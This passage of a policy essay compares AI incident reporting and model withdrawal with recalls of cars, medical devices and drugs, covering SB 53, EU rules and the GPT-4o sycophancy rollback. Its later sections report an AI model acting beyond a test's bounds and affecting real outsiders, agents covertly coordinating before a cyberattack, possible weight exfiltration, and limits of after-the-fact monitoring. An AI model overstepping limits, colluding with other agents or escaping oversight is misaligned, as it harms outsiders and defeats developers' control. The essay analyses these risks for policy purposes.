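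The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers more. Developers who sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. The Act includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, so a suicide linked to a chatbot could count as a reportable death.

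All these deadlines start when the company learns of the problem. The final text of SB 53 counts 15 days from the discovery of an incident, although an analysis for the California State Assembly described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. If a developer discovers a break-in seven months late, it could report it seven and a half months after the event and still be on time. Reporting rules can speed up a company's report to the regulator, but not its own discovery of the problem.

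The reporting rule for medical devices would suit chatbots best, because it requires a maker to report a death that its product *may* have contributed to. A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to report Adam Raine's death when it received his parents' lawsuit, without first establishing what caused the death. Many reports would concern deaths unrelated to the product, as happened after the Philips recall, so the regulator would need enough staff to investigate them.

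Outsiders can check far less under California's AI law, SB 53, than under the rules for cars and devices. NHTSA publishes carmakers' defect filings and the FDA publishes edited injury reports, so independent researchers can look for patterns in both. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor will receive the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed.

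Under California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the public will get an annual summary with anonymised totals, starting on 1 January 2027. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could help the next attacker. But the regulator could publish the model's name and the type of harm without describing the method. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025).

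### What a fast switch-off can do

The remedy for a hosted model reaches every user without a letter or a visit to a dealer, which makes it better than the remedy for any physical product in the table. If OpenAI's rollback had reached only 60% of users, the level at which many Takata campaigns stalled, 200 million people would have kept the flattering version of GPT-4o.

A developer can also justify acting on weaker evidence than a carmaker can. If it withdraws an update by mistake, it can restore the update within days, and most users will have lost little by returning to the earlier version. A carmaker that replaces two million working airbags by mistake has wasted the parts and the owners' time. Surgeons who remove a working heart lead may have injured the patient needlessly.

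The records also help after a withdrawal. Once a developer knows what a dangerous answer looks like, it can search for everyone who received one and warn them. Merck could not contact everyone who had taken Vioxx. A developer can search only the conversations it has kept, though, and some users delete theirs or pay for a service that does not store them.

These advantages are greatest when an update has an obvious fault and a good earlier version exists, as in the GPT-4o rollback. Even in that case, recognising the model's flattery on Friday instead of Sunday would have spared users about four times as much exposure to it as an instant rollback would have.

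### Why a fast switch-off may not be enough

The most serious weakness is that harm can stay hidden. GPT-4o was available for about 21 months before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for most users, and the 15-day notice period was about 2% of that time. If the families suing OpenAI are right, most of the damage happened before anyone had decided to remove the model, so a faster switch-off would have prevented little of it.

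When a model has many users, a problem can harm more people in each of those months. But developers can control how fast they release a model more easily than how soon someone recognises a problem, and the greater reach would matter less if they released each model slowly enough for their monitoring to keep up.

Commercial pressure affects the decision more when there is no easy replacement. A company loses little by restoring last week's version, but withdrawing its best model can send customers to a rival. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety, that Anthropic has given up earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility, and listed expensive safety measures it had taken. Both can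 be right, because a company may make expensive choices for safety and still be reluctant to promise the most expensive one in advance.

People grow more dependent on a model during the time it takes to recognize a defect. By the time there is good evidence of the defect, withdrawing the model may disrupt hospitals or distress vulnerable people, even though switching it off takes minutes. Developers can reduce the damage by keeping older versions ready and helping customers test a substitute in advance, but a substitute will not satisfy someone who is attached to one particular model.

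Some effects also outlast a withdrawal, as strokes did with Vioxx. But with AI, digital harm can keep spreading after the model is withdrawn, because people can copy an image or a stolen password without limit.

### Harm that is over within hours

Whether a withdrawal can help depends on how fast the damage occurs. If damage builds up evenly over a time *D*, and it takes a time *R* to notice the problem, decide and stop the model, the share of the damage that a withdrawal prevents is

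1 − *R* ÷ *D*, or nothing if *R* is longer than *D*.

A developer that takes four days to respond would prevent 87% of damage that builds up over a month, but none of the damage from an attack that takes six hours. To prevent 97% of the damage from that attack, it would have to respond within ten minutes. A committee cannot act that quickly, so the developer would need software that blocks an action before it takes effect or stops the model without waiting for a person.

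Models can already harm outsiders during a short test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

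AISI had given the model internet access, as was its usual practice then, and had switched off the safeguards used in public versions of such models, so the figure does not describe everyday use. But even while a specialist institute was testing it for dangerous abilities, the model affected outsiders before anyone stopped it.

Withdrawing a model from public use does not protect against what it does inside the company that built it. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been communicating and working together beforehand. The public had no access to these agents, so OpenAI could stop them only by controlling its own computers. The developer's staff may also be slow to suspect a system they rely on.

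METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. In mid-July, Anthropic had not released its most capable model. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual check on a single model at its public release, because by then employees and agents have already been using the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats internal use as the more likely source of catastrophic harm from misalignment, and considers irreversible and reversible threats separately. It also distinguishes monitoring that reviews a model's actions afterwards from measures that block them. Reviewing a log the next day may be enough if an agent has inserted a faulty line of code that an engineer can remove, but it is too late if the agent has sent the model's parameters to a server outside the company. The model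 is then as hard to recall as an open-weight one.

SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their AI models. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also publish how they weigh such risks before using a model extensively inside the company. The law does not require them to get outside approval first.
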